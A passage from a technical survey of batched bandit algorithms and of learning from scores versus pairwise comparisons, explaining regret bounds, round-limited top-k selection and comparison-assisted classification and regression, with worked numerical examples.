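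The bound also holds at both ends of the schedule. The first batch lasts $T^{1/B}$ steps however large the gap is, but the learner loses at most $T^{1/B}\Delta$ during it, which is below the bound for gaps up to 1. If the gap is too small to detect before the last batch begins at step $T^{1-1/B}$, then $\Delta^2$ is less than about $\log T/T^{1-1/B}$. Even a learner that chose the worse arm at every step would then lose only $T\Delta = T\Delta^2/\Delta$, which is also below the bound.

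A learner that can react after every reward has regret of order $(\log T)/\Delta$, so limiting it to $B$ batches increases regret by a factor of $T^{1/B}$. For $T = 1{,}000{,}000$, the factor is 1,000 with two batches, 100 with three, 10 with six and about 2 with 20.

Perchet and colleagues prove a slightly better bound, of order $(T/\log T)^{1/B}\log(T\Delta^2)/\Delta$. For a million steps, this reduces the first factor to about 270 with two batches and 42 with three. Their proof attributes regret from exploration to half of the steps up to the decision. It then adds the regret from two possible errors: declaring the worse arm the winner too early, and failing to declare the better arm the winner at the first batch end after the gap should be detectable. If that batch ends at step t, each error has probability at most 4t/T and adds at most TΔ regret. The total, including exploration, is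 at most 9Δt.

The constants in the bound are large. For a gap of 0.1 and a million steps, t must be at least about 82,000 for the proof to apply, which puts the bound on regret above 73,000. Always choosing the worse arm would give a regret of 100,000. The theorem therefore indicates how regret grows with T and B, but not how large it is.

With more than two arms, the learner can eliminate arms gradually. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, use a fixed schedule and grade all remaining arms equally often in each batch. When the batch ends, they drop every arm whose average falls short of the highest average by at least $\sqrt{\gamma\log(TK)/\tau}$, where τ is the number of grades per remaining arm and γ sets how cautious the test is. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order

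$$\frac{K\,T^{1/B}}{\Delta_{\min}}$$

where Δ_min is the smallest gap between the best arm and any other. The proof has to deal with the fact that nobody knows in advance how many arms will share a batch. An arm that drops out when m arms are left has received at most one m-th of the steps so far, and adding up 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on contributes a factor of about log K.

Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits*, fix the number of grades per arm instead of the size of the batch. In batch i, each remaining arm gets $T^{i/B}$ grades, rounded down, so the batches become smaller as arms drop out. Their bound is

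$$R_T \le 9\,T^{1/B}\,\ln(2KTB)\sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0}\frac{1}{\Delta_i}$$

The proof applies the two-arm argument to each arm separately. If arm i survives a batch, it has received at most about 8 ln(2KTB)/Δ_i² grades so far, and the next batch can multiply this number by at most about $T^{1/B}$.

The sum can be much smaller than K/Δ_min. Suppose the best of 100 arms has mean 1, a close rival has mean 0.99 and the other 98 have mean 0. Then K/Δ_min is 10,000, while the sum is 100 + 98 = 198. The older bound is larger because it uses the rival's gap of 0.01 for every arm, even though the 98 poor arms are much easier to rule out.

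*Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (2026) lets an adversary choose the batch schedule. Its regret bound resembles that of Gao and colleagues, but with $T^{1/B}$ replaced by a number α, where the total number of steps grows by a factor of at most 1 + α from one batch end to the next. A schedule with one sudden long batch is therefore hard even if it has many batches.

### Fewer batches for the worst case

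A designer may care only about the largest regret at any gap, rather than how the regret at each gap compares with an unrestricted learner's. With two arms, an unrestricted learner's worst-case regret is of order √T, and it occurs when the gap is around 1/√T. Regret is lower at much smaller gaps because each wrong choice loses little reward, and at much larger gaps because the learner soon identifies the better arm.

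This goal calls for a different schedule. Ignoring logarithms, a gap that shows just after a batch end $t_j$ is about $1/\sqrt{t_j}$. If the next batch ends at $t_{j+1}$, the regret is of order $t_{j+1}/\sqrt{t_j}$. To make it equal to the same number a for every batch, Perchet and colleagues set

$$t_1 = a, \qquad t_{j+1} = a\sqrt{t_j}$$

The batches then end at $a$, $a^{3/2}$, $a^{7/4}$ and so on, and the last one ends at $a^{2-2^{1-B}}$. This has to equal T, so

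$$a = T^{1/(2-2^{1-B})}$$

The number a is also the order of the worst-case regret. The next table compares it with the worst case for batches that grow by a constant factor, which is of order $T^{(B+1)/(2B)}$. The figures for T = 1,000,000 leave out constants and logarithms:

| Batches | Worst-case exponent | Worst-case regret | Batch ends before T | Worst-case regret with constant growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
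| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 31,600 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 2,680 | 2,680; 139,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 1,580 | 1,580; 63,100; 398,000 | 5,620 |

Without a limit on batches, the figure would be 1,000. Four batches come within a factor of 1.6 of it, and five within 1.25. In general, the factor is $T^{1/(2(2^B-1))}$, and since $2^B$ doubles with each additional batch, about log log T batches are enough to make it a constant. The factor $T^{1/B}$ falls much more slowly and becomes a constant only when B is of order log T. For a million steps, that means about 14 batches instead of about four.

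The worst-case schedule uses few batches but performs poorly on easy problems. With four batches, the first lasts 1,580 steps even if the gap is 0.5, which could be detected after about 55. The learner then loses about 400 instead of 14. This matters to a drug company that expects either a large effect or none, but a worst-case guarantee doesn't reflect it because 400 is still below the worst-case loss of 1,580.

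Equal batches, which are common in clinical trials with interim analyses, do badly on both goals. If a million steps are divided into five equal batches, the first contains 200,000 steps, so the learner chooses the worse arm 100,000 times before it sees any results.

The worst-case schedule also did well in simulations. Perchet and colleagues simulated two arms with means of 0.5 and 0.6 under four kinds of noise, 100 times for each value of T. They compared five-batch schedules with UCB2, a standard algorithm that uses roughly 50 batches. UCB2 usually had lower regret, but the five-batch worst-case schedule did better with normal noise and T between 10,000 and 40,000. They calculate that the worst-case schedule would take 1.5 years in a trial that measures outcomes after six months, while UCB2 could need 56 batches, or 28 years.

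Gao and colleagues tested three arms over 50,000 steps, with a mean reward of 0.6 for the best arm and 0.5 for the others. The worst-case schedule typically had the lowest regret of the three schedules, and four batches were enough to come close to an algorithm with no batch limit. However, they set γ to 1, while their theorem requires at least 12, so the tested algorithm drops arms much more readily than the one the theorem covers.

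The double logarithm also appears when the best arm depends on features of each case, such as a patient's age. In this setting, the margin parameter describes how often the arms are nearly tied. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) shows that a learner that doesn't know this parameter needs about log log T batches to perform almost as well as one that does, and that this many is enough.

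### Every schedule has a gap it handles badly

Perchet and colleagues also proved that no other method with B batches can do substantially better with two arms, and Gao and colleagues extended the proof to K arms. For a fixed schedule and two arms, the argument goes as follows:

1. Let the batches end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_B = T$, and set $t_0 = 0$.
2. Pick a gap Δ and consider two problems. Arm 1 has mean Δ in both, while arm 2 has mean 0 in one problem and 2Δ in the other. A wrong choice costs Δ either way.
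3. During batch j, the learner knows at most $t_{j-1}$ grades. With normal noise of variance 1, whatever method it uses, its chance of choosing the wrong arm, averaged over the two problems, is at least $\tfrac14\exp(-2t_{j-1}\Delta^2)$.
4. Adding up all the steps shows that in at least one of the two problems

$$R_T \ge \Delta\sum_{j=1}^{B}\frac{t_j-t_{j-1}}{4}\exp(-2t_{j-1}\Delta^2)$$

5. Now choose the gap to suit batch j, with $\Delta = 1/\sqrt{t_{j-1}}$, or Δ = 1 for the first batch. The exponential is then at least $e^{-2}$ in this batch and all earlier ones, so the regret is at least of order $t_j/\sqrt{t_{j-1}}$.

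This gives B gaps, one for each batch. Each gap is just too small to detect from the data available when its batch begins, so the learner must play the whole batch without knowing which arm is better.

Multiplying each regret by its gap measures how much the schedule loses relative to 1/Δ. The result is $t_1$ for the first batch and $t_j/t_{j-1}$ for each later one. The product of these B numbers is T, so at least one of them is $T^{1/B}$ or more. With three batches that end at steps 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000, all three numbers are 100. A learner could do better on large gaps by ending the first batch at step 50, but this would raise the second number to 200 and make the learner do worse on a gap of about 0.14.

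The worst-case bound follows from the same family. If every regret in it is at most $a$, then $t_1$ is at most $a$, $t_2$ is at most $a^{3/2}$, and so on. This is the same recursion as in the worst-case schedule, so $a$ must be at least of order $T^{1/(2-2^{1-B})}$.

These lower bounds match the upper bounds up to logarithmic factors. Because of those factors, Gao and colleagues prove only that the best gap-dependent regret requires on the order of log T/log log T batches, slightly fewer than the log T known to be enough. For the best worst-case regret, on the order of log log T batches are necessary and sufficient.

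### Choosing batch sizes during learning

The argument above assumes a fixed schedule. A learner might instead use the grades from each batch to decide how long the next one should be. For example, it could make the next batch short if one arm is already well ahead.

No fixed family of problems is certain to defeat every such learner, so Gao and colleagues tailor the problems to the learner. They set B checkpoints at the ends of the batches in the worst-case schedule. However the learner chooses its batches, at least one batch must start before a checkpoint and last at least until the next checkpoint. When that batch starts, the learner has too few grades to detect a gap of about one over the square root of the earlier checkpoint, and it then goes a long time without new information.

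The learner can't avoid this by adjusting its batches to the problem, because the grades before each checkpoint look almost the same in all the problems that matter. Each of the B possible long batches has some probability of occurring in its own problem. These probabilities add up to at least one half, so at least one of them is 1/(2B) or more, and the regret in that problem is large.

Choosing batch sizes during learning can therefore improve both the worst-case and the gap-dependent regret by at most a factor of order B². Since B is at most of order log T in the cases of interest, this factor is small compared with powers of T. Gao and colleagues left open whether such an improvement is achievable or the B² is an artefact of the proof. *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026) similarly concludes that adaptive batches have essentially the same worst-case regret as fixed ones when the arms are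 points and the mean score is a smooth function of the point.

Adaptive batch sizes do help Esfandiari and colleagues, who replace K/Δ_min with the sum of the 1/Δ_i. This is compatible with the result of Gao and colleagues, who consider the worst case among problems in which every gap is at least Δ. In that case all the other arms can be equally close to the best, so the sum is (K − 1)/Δ. Adapting the batch sizes helps when some arms are much worse than others, but it doesn't remove the factor $T^{1/B}$.

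All these methods also rely on each arm's mean score staying fixed. Esfandiari and colleagues show that if an adversary can set the scores for every step in advance, any learner's regret is at least of order T/B, even with adaptive batches. A learner then needs at least about √(T/K) batches to reach the best possible regret, which is of order √(KT). For two arms and a million steps, that is around 700 batches, whereas four are nearly enough when the means are fixed.

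### Finding the most biased coins

Even fewer rounds can be enough when bad choices along the way don't matter and the learner knows roughly how large the gap is. In *Learning with Limited Rounds of Adaptivity*, Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2017) study how many tosses it takes to find the k coins most likely to land heads among n coins whose chances are unknown. Each coin is an arm whose score is always 0 or 1. The gap Δ_k is the difference in the chance of heads between the k-th most likely coin and the next, and the algorithm is given a lower bound Δ on it.

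Classifying one coin with error probability δ takes about log(1/δ)/Δ² tosses. With a single round, the algorithm must classify all n coins correctly, so δ has to be around 1/n and the total is of order n log n/Δ². With two rounds, the algorithm can make many mistakes in the first. For k = 1, it tosses each coin about log log n/Δ² times, which leaves about n/log n candidates. Tossing each of these log n/Δ² times in the second round adds only about n/Δ² tosses.

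The general algorithm repeats this idea. Write $\mathrm{ilog}^{(r)}(m)$ for the logarithm applied r times to m, with a minimum of 1. With r rounds left and m coins remaining, the algorithm works like this:

1. It tosses every remaining coin $\frac{2}{\Delta^2}\left(\mathrm{ilog}^{(r)}(m)+\log(8k/\delta)\right)$ times.
2. It keeps the $k + m/\mathrm{ilog}^{(r-1)}(m)$ coins with the highest share of heads.
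3. It continues with r − 1 rounds and half the permitted error. If no more than 2k coins remain, it goes straight to a final round.
4. In the final round, it returns the k coins with the highest share of heads.

A round can go wrong if one of the k best coins looks much worse than it is, or if too many poor coins look much better than they are. Each of these has probability at most δ/4, which leaves δ/2 for the remaining rounds. Mistakes about individual poor coins are harmless as long as there is room for those coins among the survivors. Earlier algorithms dropped a constant fraction of the coins in each round and so needed on the order of log n rounds.

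The algorithm finds the k most biased coins with probability at least 1 − δ, using order

$$\frac{n}{\Delta_k^2}\left(\mathrm{ilog}^{(r)}(n)+\log\frac{k}{\delta}\right)$$

tosses, provided that the lower bound Δ is close to Δ_k. For a million coins, k = 1, a gap of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives these values, with constants set to one and logarithms in base 2:

| Rounds | $\mathrm{ilog}^{(r)}(n)$ | Total tosses |
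|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 | 2.4 billion |
| 2 | 4.3 | 860 million |
| 3 | 2.1 | 640 million |
| 4 | 1.1 | 540 million |

Most of the reduction in tosses comes from the second round. After that, the total falls slowly because the log(k/δ) term is the same for any number of rounds. With log\*(n) rounds, the first term is a constant, and the algorithm needs on the order of n log(k/δ)/Δ_k² tosses, which is optimal in the worst case. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that five rounds are enough for any realistic number of coins.

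The number of rounds needed to find the best item under constant noise also depended on log-star. The two problems are alike when a lower bound Δ on the gap is known, because the algorithm can plan as if every good coin were exactly Δ better than every poor one.

### Why the coins need these rounds

The matching lower bound says that any algorithm with r rounds needs at least order

$$\frac{n}{\Delta^2 r^4}\,\mathrm{ilog}^{(r)}\!\left(\frac{n}{k}\right)$$

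tosses to succeed with probability 3/4. For k = 1, the proof hides a single heavy coin, with bias p + Δ, at random among n − 1 coins with bias p. Each toss in the first round provides at most order Δ²/n bits of information about where the heavy coin is. If the algorithm tosses the coins s·n/Δ² times in total, it learns only about s bits, so the heavy coin is still almost equally likely to be any of roughly $n/2^{O(s)}$ coins.

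With one round, s must therefore be of order log n. For more rounds, the proof is by contradiction. Suppose an algorithm with r rounds used too few tosses. After an uninformative first round, its remaining r − 1 rounds would have to solve the same problem on a slightly smaller set of coins. Those rounds could then serve as an algorithm for the smaller problem, with coins of bias p tossed in place of the missing ones, and would use fewer tosses than the lower bound for r − 1 rounds allows. To extend the result to larger k, the proof splits the coins into k groups and hides one heavy coin in each.

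For constant k, it follows that an algorithm limited to order n/Δ² tosses needs almost log\*(n) rounds.

The algorithm depends heavily on knowing a lower bound for the gap. In *Batched Coarse Ranking in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Karpov and Zhang (2020) study the case where no such bound is known, for the more general task of sorting arms into groups of given sizes. They measure difficulty by H, the sum of 1/Δ_i² over all arms, where Δ_i is an arm's distance from the nearest group it doesn't belong to. With n arms, R rounds and a fixed budget, their algorithm needs about $n^{1/R}\,R\,H$ tosses, ignoring logarithms. For a million arms, $n^{1/R}$ is 1,000 with two rounds and 100 with three. The same factor appears for regret, with the number of steps in place of the number of arms.

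If the algorithm has to reach a given error probability instead, it needs about log(1/Δ_min) rounds. It begins with a coarse estimate of every mean and halves the permitted error in each round, so it doesn't spend thousands of tosses on an arm when a few dozen are enough. A smallest gap of 0.01 takes about seven rounds. Karpov and Zhang prove nearly matching lower bounds for both versions, even for finding only the single best arm. Log-star rounds are therefore enough when the gap is known, but not in general when the algorithm must adapt to unknown gaps.

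### Turning a duel into a coin toss

The coin algorithm also works with duels. To toss coin i, the learner draws one of the other n − 1 items at random and lets item i compete against it. Item i wins with probability

$$\tau_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} P(i \text{ beats } j)$$

The bias of each item's coin is the item's Borda score, so the k most biased coins are the k items with the highest Borda scores. The learner can draw all the opponents for a round before the round starts, so the method doesn't need extra rounds. It finds the top k with order n log(k/δ)/Δ_k² duels in log\*(n) rounds, where Δ_k is now a gap in Borda scores. It requires no assumption about how the duel probabilities are related to each other.

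In the opening example with three answers, the scores are 0.69, 0.55 and 0.26, so the best answer leads by 0.14. Under Bradley-Terry or the constant-noise model, the Borda order always matches the true order. When preferences are less regular, the method can miss the Condorcet winner, as in the earlier example of X, Y and Z.

To prove the lower bound, Agarwal and colleagues need to turn coins back into duels, which isn't always possible. With only two items, for example, the Borda scores can't be 0.9 and 0.8, because one item wins exactly when the other loses. They therefore add n dummy items to the n items that represent the coins. Duels between two coin items or between two dummies are even. An item whose coin has bias 1/2 + ε beats each dummy with a probability slightly below 1/2 + 2ε, which makes its Borda score exactly 1/2 + ε. The lower bound for coins then also applies to duels.

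Choosing opponents at random can also greatly increase the feedback a search needs. Suppose item 1 beats item 2 with probability 0.60, both beat each of 998 weaker items with probability 0.78, and the weaker items beat each other with probability 0.50. These probabilities satisfy SST and STI. But items 1 and 2 have different chances of winning only when they face each other, which happens in an average of one duel out of 999, so their Borda scores differ by only 0.0002. By the inverse-square rule, separating them takes about 25 million units of feedback, while direct duels between them would take 100. To avoid this waste, an algorithm must choose opponents deliberately, as the 2022 algorithms for batched duels do.

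## The first methods to combine scores with comparisons, 2014 to 2020

Whether to ask for scores or duels depends on how much information each provides. Suppose a learner has n queries to estimate the difference between the mean scores of two arms. If scores have variance σ² and the learner splits the queries evenly between the arms, each arm's average has variance 2σ²/n, and the difference between the averages has variance 4σ²/n. If a duel instead returns the difference between the means plus noise of variance τ², the average of n duels has variance τ²/n. Duels are therefore better when τ² < 4σ².

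If a judge privately grades both arms and reports the difference, then τ² = 2σ², and n duels are worth 2n scores because the judge grades two arms in each duel. If a score costs c_S and a duel costs c_D, the learner should compare τ²c_D with 4σ²c_S, so this judge's duels are worth using if each costs at most twice as much as a score.

The advantage of duels shrinks when there are more arms, because each score helps compare its arm with all the others. With K arms and the queries spread evenly over arms or pairs, the estimated difference between two arms has variance 2Kσ²/n from scores and (K − 1)τ²/n from duels. Duels are therefore better if τ² is below 2σ²K/(K − 1).

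Real duels return only a yes or a no, in effect the sign of the noisy difference. If the noise is normal and the arms are almost equal, this raises the variance by a factor of only π/2, or about 1.57. The table shows how noisy duels can be before scores become the better choice:

| Arms | Largest τ² if duels return a difference | Largest τ² if duels return yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00σ² | 2.55σ² |
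| 3 | 3.00σ² | 1.91σ² |
| 10 | 2.22σ² | 1.41σ² |
| 100 | 2.02σ² | 1.29σ² |

With three or more closely matched arms, yes-or-no duels are therefore worth using only if judges compare more accurately than they would by grading each arm privately. Duels also measure large differences poorly. If one arm is better by 3τ, it wins 99.9% of its duels, and the estimated difference has about 69 times the variance it would have if each duel returned the difference itself. A few duels are still enough to show which arm is better.

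### Do people compare better than they score?

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, studied the choice between the two signals for K items with unknown utilities. With n scores of variance σ², the squared error per item is σ²K/n. With n yes-or-no duels, the worst-case error of the best estimator lies between

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{\tau^2K}{n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{\tau^2K}{n}, \qquad \kappa=\Phi(2B/\tau)\,\bigl(1-\Phi(2B/\tau)\bigr)$$

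where Φ is the normal distribution function and B is the largest absolute utility the model allows, with utilities centred on zero. Both errors depend on n and K in the same way. The choice therefore depends only on the noise levels and B, and a larger budget doesn't change it.

The constants are too loose to show whether duels or scores are better in most real cases. If B equals τ, the bounds guarantee that duels are better only when a score's variance is at least 10,000 times τ², and that scores are better only when it is below about 0.00002 times τ².

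The error also depends on which pairs are compared. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) shows that spreading duels over all pairs gives the lowest possible error up to a constant factor, as does comparing every item with one reference item. A chain, in which each item meets only its neighbours, is much worse because errors add up along it. For 100 items and duels that return a difference, the paper's formula gives a total error about 34 times as large for the chain as for all pairs, and about twice as large for the single reference item.

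To find out how noisy people's answers are, they ran seven experiments on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each had 100 workers, who received either the scoring or the comparing version of a task at random. The researchers then turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, counting a tie as half an error. The table gives the share of wrong comparisons and the median time per task:

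| Task | Wrong, from duels | Wrong, from scores | Time, duels | Time, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
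| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

The last two tasks have no right answers, so their figures are the share of answers on which workers disagreed. Duels were more accurate in six of the seven tasks, though the difference is small in several. People evidently don't compare two things by grading each and subtracting, since duels would then have no advantage in this table.

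Duels were faster than scores in every task, but the times are for whole tasks. Workers in the comparing group saw the questions in pairs, so if each question appeared in only one pair, they gave half as many answers, and a single duel took about as long as a single score.

Lower noise per answer doesn't always give a better final estimate. For three of the tasks, the researchers repeatedly drew five workers from each group and estimated all the values from their answers. For distances, the squared error per item was 0.168 with duels and 0.330 with scores. For piano notes, it was 0.444 with duels and 0.508 with scores. For spelling mistakes, where the two kinds of answer were about equally noisy, the error was slightly lower with scores, at 0.350, than with duels, at 0.358. According to the 2014 paper, the researchers first rescaled every set of estimates to run from −1 to 1, as the true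 values did. This gave the duel estimates a level and scale that didn't come from the workers' answers.

The result for distances deserves some caution because the error that Shah and colleagues reported for scored distances fell from 46% in 2014 to 20% in 2015, while the final estimates stayed the same. The estimates from scores have a rank correlation of 0.085 with the true distances, which means that about 46% of pairs are in the wrong order. This is much closer to the error reported in 2014 than to the one reported in 2015.

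Their practical advice, which isn't specific to this task, is that an organiser should first collect a few answers of each kind to questions with known answers and measure the noise.

### Using a reward algorithm to choose duels

In 2014, algorithms for scores were much more developed than algorithms for duels, so Ailon and colleagues looked for a way to apply score algorithms to duels. They assume that each arm has a utility between 0 and 1, drawn from a distribution that depends only on that arm. If the utilities in a duel are u and v, the second arm wins with probability (1 + v − u)/2, a rule called the linear link. The learner never observes the utilities, and its regret is the best arm's mean utility minus the average utility of the two arms it chose.

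The obvious method, treating each pair as a single arm and "the first arm won" as its reward, fails badly because the highest-reward pair is the best arm against the worst. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) proves that regret then grows in proportion to the number of steps, unless all options are equally good. With the three answers graded 0.80, 0.75 and 0.40, the learner would keep matching answer 1 against answer 3 and lose 0.20 each time.

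The method works if the opponent stays fixed. Suppose the left-hand arm comes from a fixed mix of the three answers with average utility 0.65. Answer 1 then wins on the right with probability 0.575, answer 2 with 0.55 and answer 3 with 0.375. These probabilities act as ordinary rewards, with gaps half as large as those between the utilities, so any bandit algorithm can choose the right-hand arm.

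However, a poor opponent costs regret too, so the left-hand arm has to improve over time. Ailon and colleagues propose three ways to achieve this:

- **Doubler** works in phases of 2, 4, 8 and so on steps. In each phase, it draws the left-hand arm at random from the right-hand choices of the previous phase, and restarts the bandit algorithm on the right.
- **MultiSBM** runs a separate bandit algorithm for each possible left-hand arm. The right-hand arm of one step becomes the left-hand arm of the next.
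- **Sparring** lets two bandit algorithms play each other. The one whose arm wins gets a reward of 1, and the other gets 0.

H denotes the sum of 1/Δ_i over all arms except the best, where Δ_i is the gap in utility between arm i and the best arm. A standard bandit algorithm such as UCB has regret of order H log T when it receives scores. Doubler's regret is of order H log² T, because it adds regret proportional to about log T in each of about log T phases. Its advantage is that it also works for infinitely many arms, for example when utility is a linear function of an arm's features. Doubler changes opponents only about log T times, but the right-hand side still updates after every duel, so it isn't a method for few rounds.

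MultiSBM's bound returns to order H log T in the long run. If the best arm appears often on the left, its bandit algorithm learns quickly, which makes the best arm appear more often on the right and then on the left again. The bound also has a term of order HK ln K, which can remain the larger term for a very long time. With six arms and 32,000 steps, K ln K (10.8) is close to ln T (10.4), but with 100 arms K ln K is 460.

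Sparring had no proven regret bound, because the rewards of each of its two algorithms depend on what the other is learning. But it had the lowest regret in all 16 experiments, and MultiSBM was usually among the next best. The experiments used six arms, up to 32,000 steps and three different link functions. One experiment took its duel probabilities from a real search engine.

The assumption on utilities is strong. The linear link requires every arm's dueling gap to be half its reward gap, but in the opening example the dueling gap is twice the reward gap for answer 2 and 0.7 times the reward gap for answer 3. More importantly, if each arm has a single utility, the same arm is the best choice against every opponent. This does not hold in the earlier example, where X is the Condorcet winner but Y does much better than X against Z. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) calls utility-based duels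 "overly restrictive in practice" and extends the reduction to duels where the only assumption is that a Condorcet winner exists.

A reduction in the other direction is easy under the linear link. To simulate a duel, the learner scores both arms, getting u for the first and v for the second, and declares the second the winner with probability (1 + v − u)/2. A dueling algorithm can then solve a reward problem with at most twice its own regret, so the lower bounds for rewards also apply to duels, up to a constant.

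### Comparisons to order the points, labels to set the level

These reductions replace one signal with the other. Other methods use both signals, each for what it does best. They use comparisons to order the items and a few scores to map that order to numeric values.

The simplest case is a set of n points on a line, where all points beyond an unknown cutoff are positive and the rest are negative. Each label is a score with only two values. The learner can see the order of the points, so it can find the cutoff by binary search with about log n labels. If the points lie in a plane and an unknown straight line separates the positives from the negatives, there is no such order to search, and in the worst case the learner has to ask for almost every label.

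Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017), in *Active classification with comparison queries*, restore the order with comparisons. Their example is a restaurant guide that asks whether a person liked a restaurant, and which of two restaurants the person liked more. Each restaurant is a point x, and an unknown function f, linear up to a constant, determines both answers. The label is the sign of f(x), and a comparison shows which of two points has the higher value. In the plane, the algorithm repeats these steps:

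1. It draws 30 of the unlabelled points at random and asks for their labels.
2. It uses at most 30 comparisons to find the positive point q and the negative point v that are closest to the boundary.
3. It draws the smallest convex polygon around the positive points. The two edges that meet at q form an angle, and every point inside this angle must be positive. The same construction at v gives points that must be negative.

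Suppose the positive points are p = (1, 4), q = (2, 2) and r = (5, 1), and comparisons show that q is closest to the boundary. Then the point (4, 3), which equals p + r − q, is positive too:

$$f(4,3)=f(p)+f(r)-f(q)\ \ge\ f(p)\ >\ 0$$

The labels alone are not enough to prove this, because (4, 3) lies outside the triangle formed by the three points. The proof also needs the comparison, which shows that f(r) is at least f(q).

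Each pass has at least a one-half chance of labeling at least half of the remaining points. Labeling a million points therefore takes about 40 passes on average, which use at most about 2,400 queries, half of them for labels.

The method doesn't extend to three dimensions in general. Kane and colleagues construct n points for which any algorithm needs on the order of n queries, even when it can use both kinds of query. Many different boundaries put these points in the same order, so an algorithm can't use comparisons to distinguish them.

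They get back to about log n queries if each point takes few bits to write down, or if there is a margin, meaning that no point is extremely close to the boundary. In d dimensions, with points at most ρ from the origin and at least γ from the boundary, the number of queries is of order d log(ρ/γ) log n, up to smaller logarithmic factors.

Both results assume every answer is correct. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) allows for errors, but one of its bounds improves on a label-only method in just a narrow range of noise conditions.

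### From an order to actual values

Labels can also be numbers, such as prices. Xu, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Regression with Comparisons*, estimate an unknown function from n points that comparisons have ranked, m of which also have noisy numerical labels. Their algorithm has four steps, illustrated here with invented prices for nine flats:

1. It sorts the flats by price, using comparisons only.
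2. It takes the labelled flats in this order and finds the non-decreasing sequence closest to their labels. Statisticians call this isotonic regression. If a flat has a higher label than the next one up, the two get their average.
3. It gives each unlabelled flat the value of the nearest labelled flat below it in the ranking, or zero if there is none.
4. For a new flat, it uses the value of the flat with the most similar features.

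| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | – | 60 | – | – | 110 | 90 | – | 150 | – |
| After step 2 | – | 60 | – | – | 100 | 100 | – | 150 | – |
| Estimate | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 150 | 150 |

According to the ranking, the fifth flat can't be worth more than the sixth, so their labels, 110 and 90, must contain errors. Averaging the two labels removes part of the noise.

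If the function doesn't change abruptly (technically, if it is Lipschitz) and each point has d features, the mean squared error with labels alone is of order $m^{-2/(2+d)}$. With a perfect ranking, it is

$$m^{-2/3} + n^{-2/d}$$

up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. The first term no longer depends on d, because ranking turns the problem into one with a single dimension. The second term remains because a new flat may differ from every flat in the ranking.

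Suppose there are four features and each source of error should be about 0.01. With all constants set to one, learning from labels alone would require a million of them. With a ranking, the learner needs 1,000 labels and 10,000 ranked points, which take roughly 130,000 comparisons to sort. With eight features, it still needs 1,000 labels but must rank 100 million points. Ranking is therefore worthwhile only if comparisons are very easy to collect.

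Ranking errors increase the prediction error by at most order √ν, where ν is the share of pairs in the wrong order. For ν = 0.01 this is 0.1, ten times the target in the example. The proven lower bound is of order ν², or 0.0001, so the true increase could be far smaller. To guard against a bad ranking, Xu and colleagues also fit a model without it and keep whichever model predicts better on labels they set aside.

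If each comparison is correct with a fixed probability above one half, on the order of n log n adaptive comparisons produce a ranking good enough to preserve the rate for four or more features. The labelled points are a random sample, so their labels can all come in one round, but the sorting needs further rounds.

The division of labour is even clearer if the value is a linear function ⟨w, x⟩ of the features. The weights w and 2w give the same answer to every comparison, so comparisons reveal only the direction of w, and labels have to provide its length. The algorithm first estimates a direction v of length one. It then chooses the length r that best fits the labels:

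$$r=\frac{\sum_i \langle v,x_i\rangle\,y_i}{\sum_i \langle v,x_i\rangle^2}$$

Suppose the direction v is (0.6, 0.8), and two labelled points with ⟨v, x⟩ equal to 1 and 2 have labels 5.2 and 9.6. Then r = (5.2 + 19.2)/5 = 4.88, and the estimated weights are about (2.9, 3.9).

With accurate, adaptively chosen comparisons, the error is of order 1/m + exp(−n/d), where n now counts comparisons. With labels alone, it is of order d/m. For 100 features and an error of about 0.01, again ignoring constants, 100 labels and about 460 comparisons replace 10,000 labels. The reduction is much larger than in the nonparametric case because every comparison constrains the same 100 weights.

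Xu and colleagues also tested their methods on estimating people's ages from photographs and the asking prices of Airbnb listings. They collected both labels and comparisons from crowd workers. For the same amount of worker time, combining the two was significantly more accurate than standard regression on labels.

### Finding every arm above a threshold

The goal in a bandit problem may be to find all arms whose mean score reaches a threshold, such as every answer good enough to publish. Duels alone can't solve this problem, because they only compare arms with each other. If all three grades in the opening example fell by 0.3, the duel results could stay the same, but answer 2 would drop below a threshold of 0.5.

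Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholding Bandit Problem with Both Duels and Pulls*, let the learner choose between a duel and a "pull", their word for a score, at every step. One could sort all the arms with duels and then find the threshold by binary search. But this would waste duels on separating arms that are almost equal and nowhere near the threshold. Their algorithm, Rank-Search, therefore alternates between rough sorting and searching:

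1. It matches each undecided arm against random opponents, about log(8m/δ)/γ² times in the first pass, where m is the number of undecided arms, δ the permitted probability of error and γ the precision, which starts at 1/4.
2. It sorts the undecided arms by their share of wins and scores the middle one until it is clearly above or below the threshold. It then moves to the lower or upper half and repeats this until it finds the boundary.
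3. It accepts every arm whose share of wins is more than 2γ above that of the lowest arm on the upper side of the boundary. It rejects arms on the lower side by the same rule. The arms it has scored are already decided.
4. It reduces γ by a constant factor and continues with the arms that are left.

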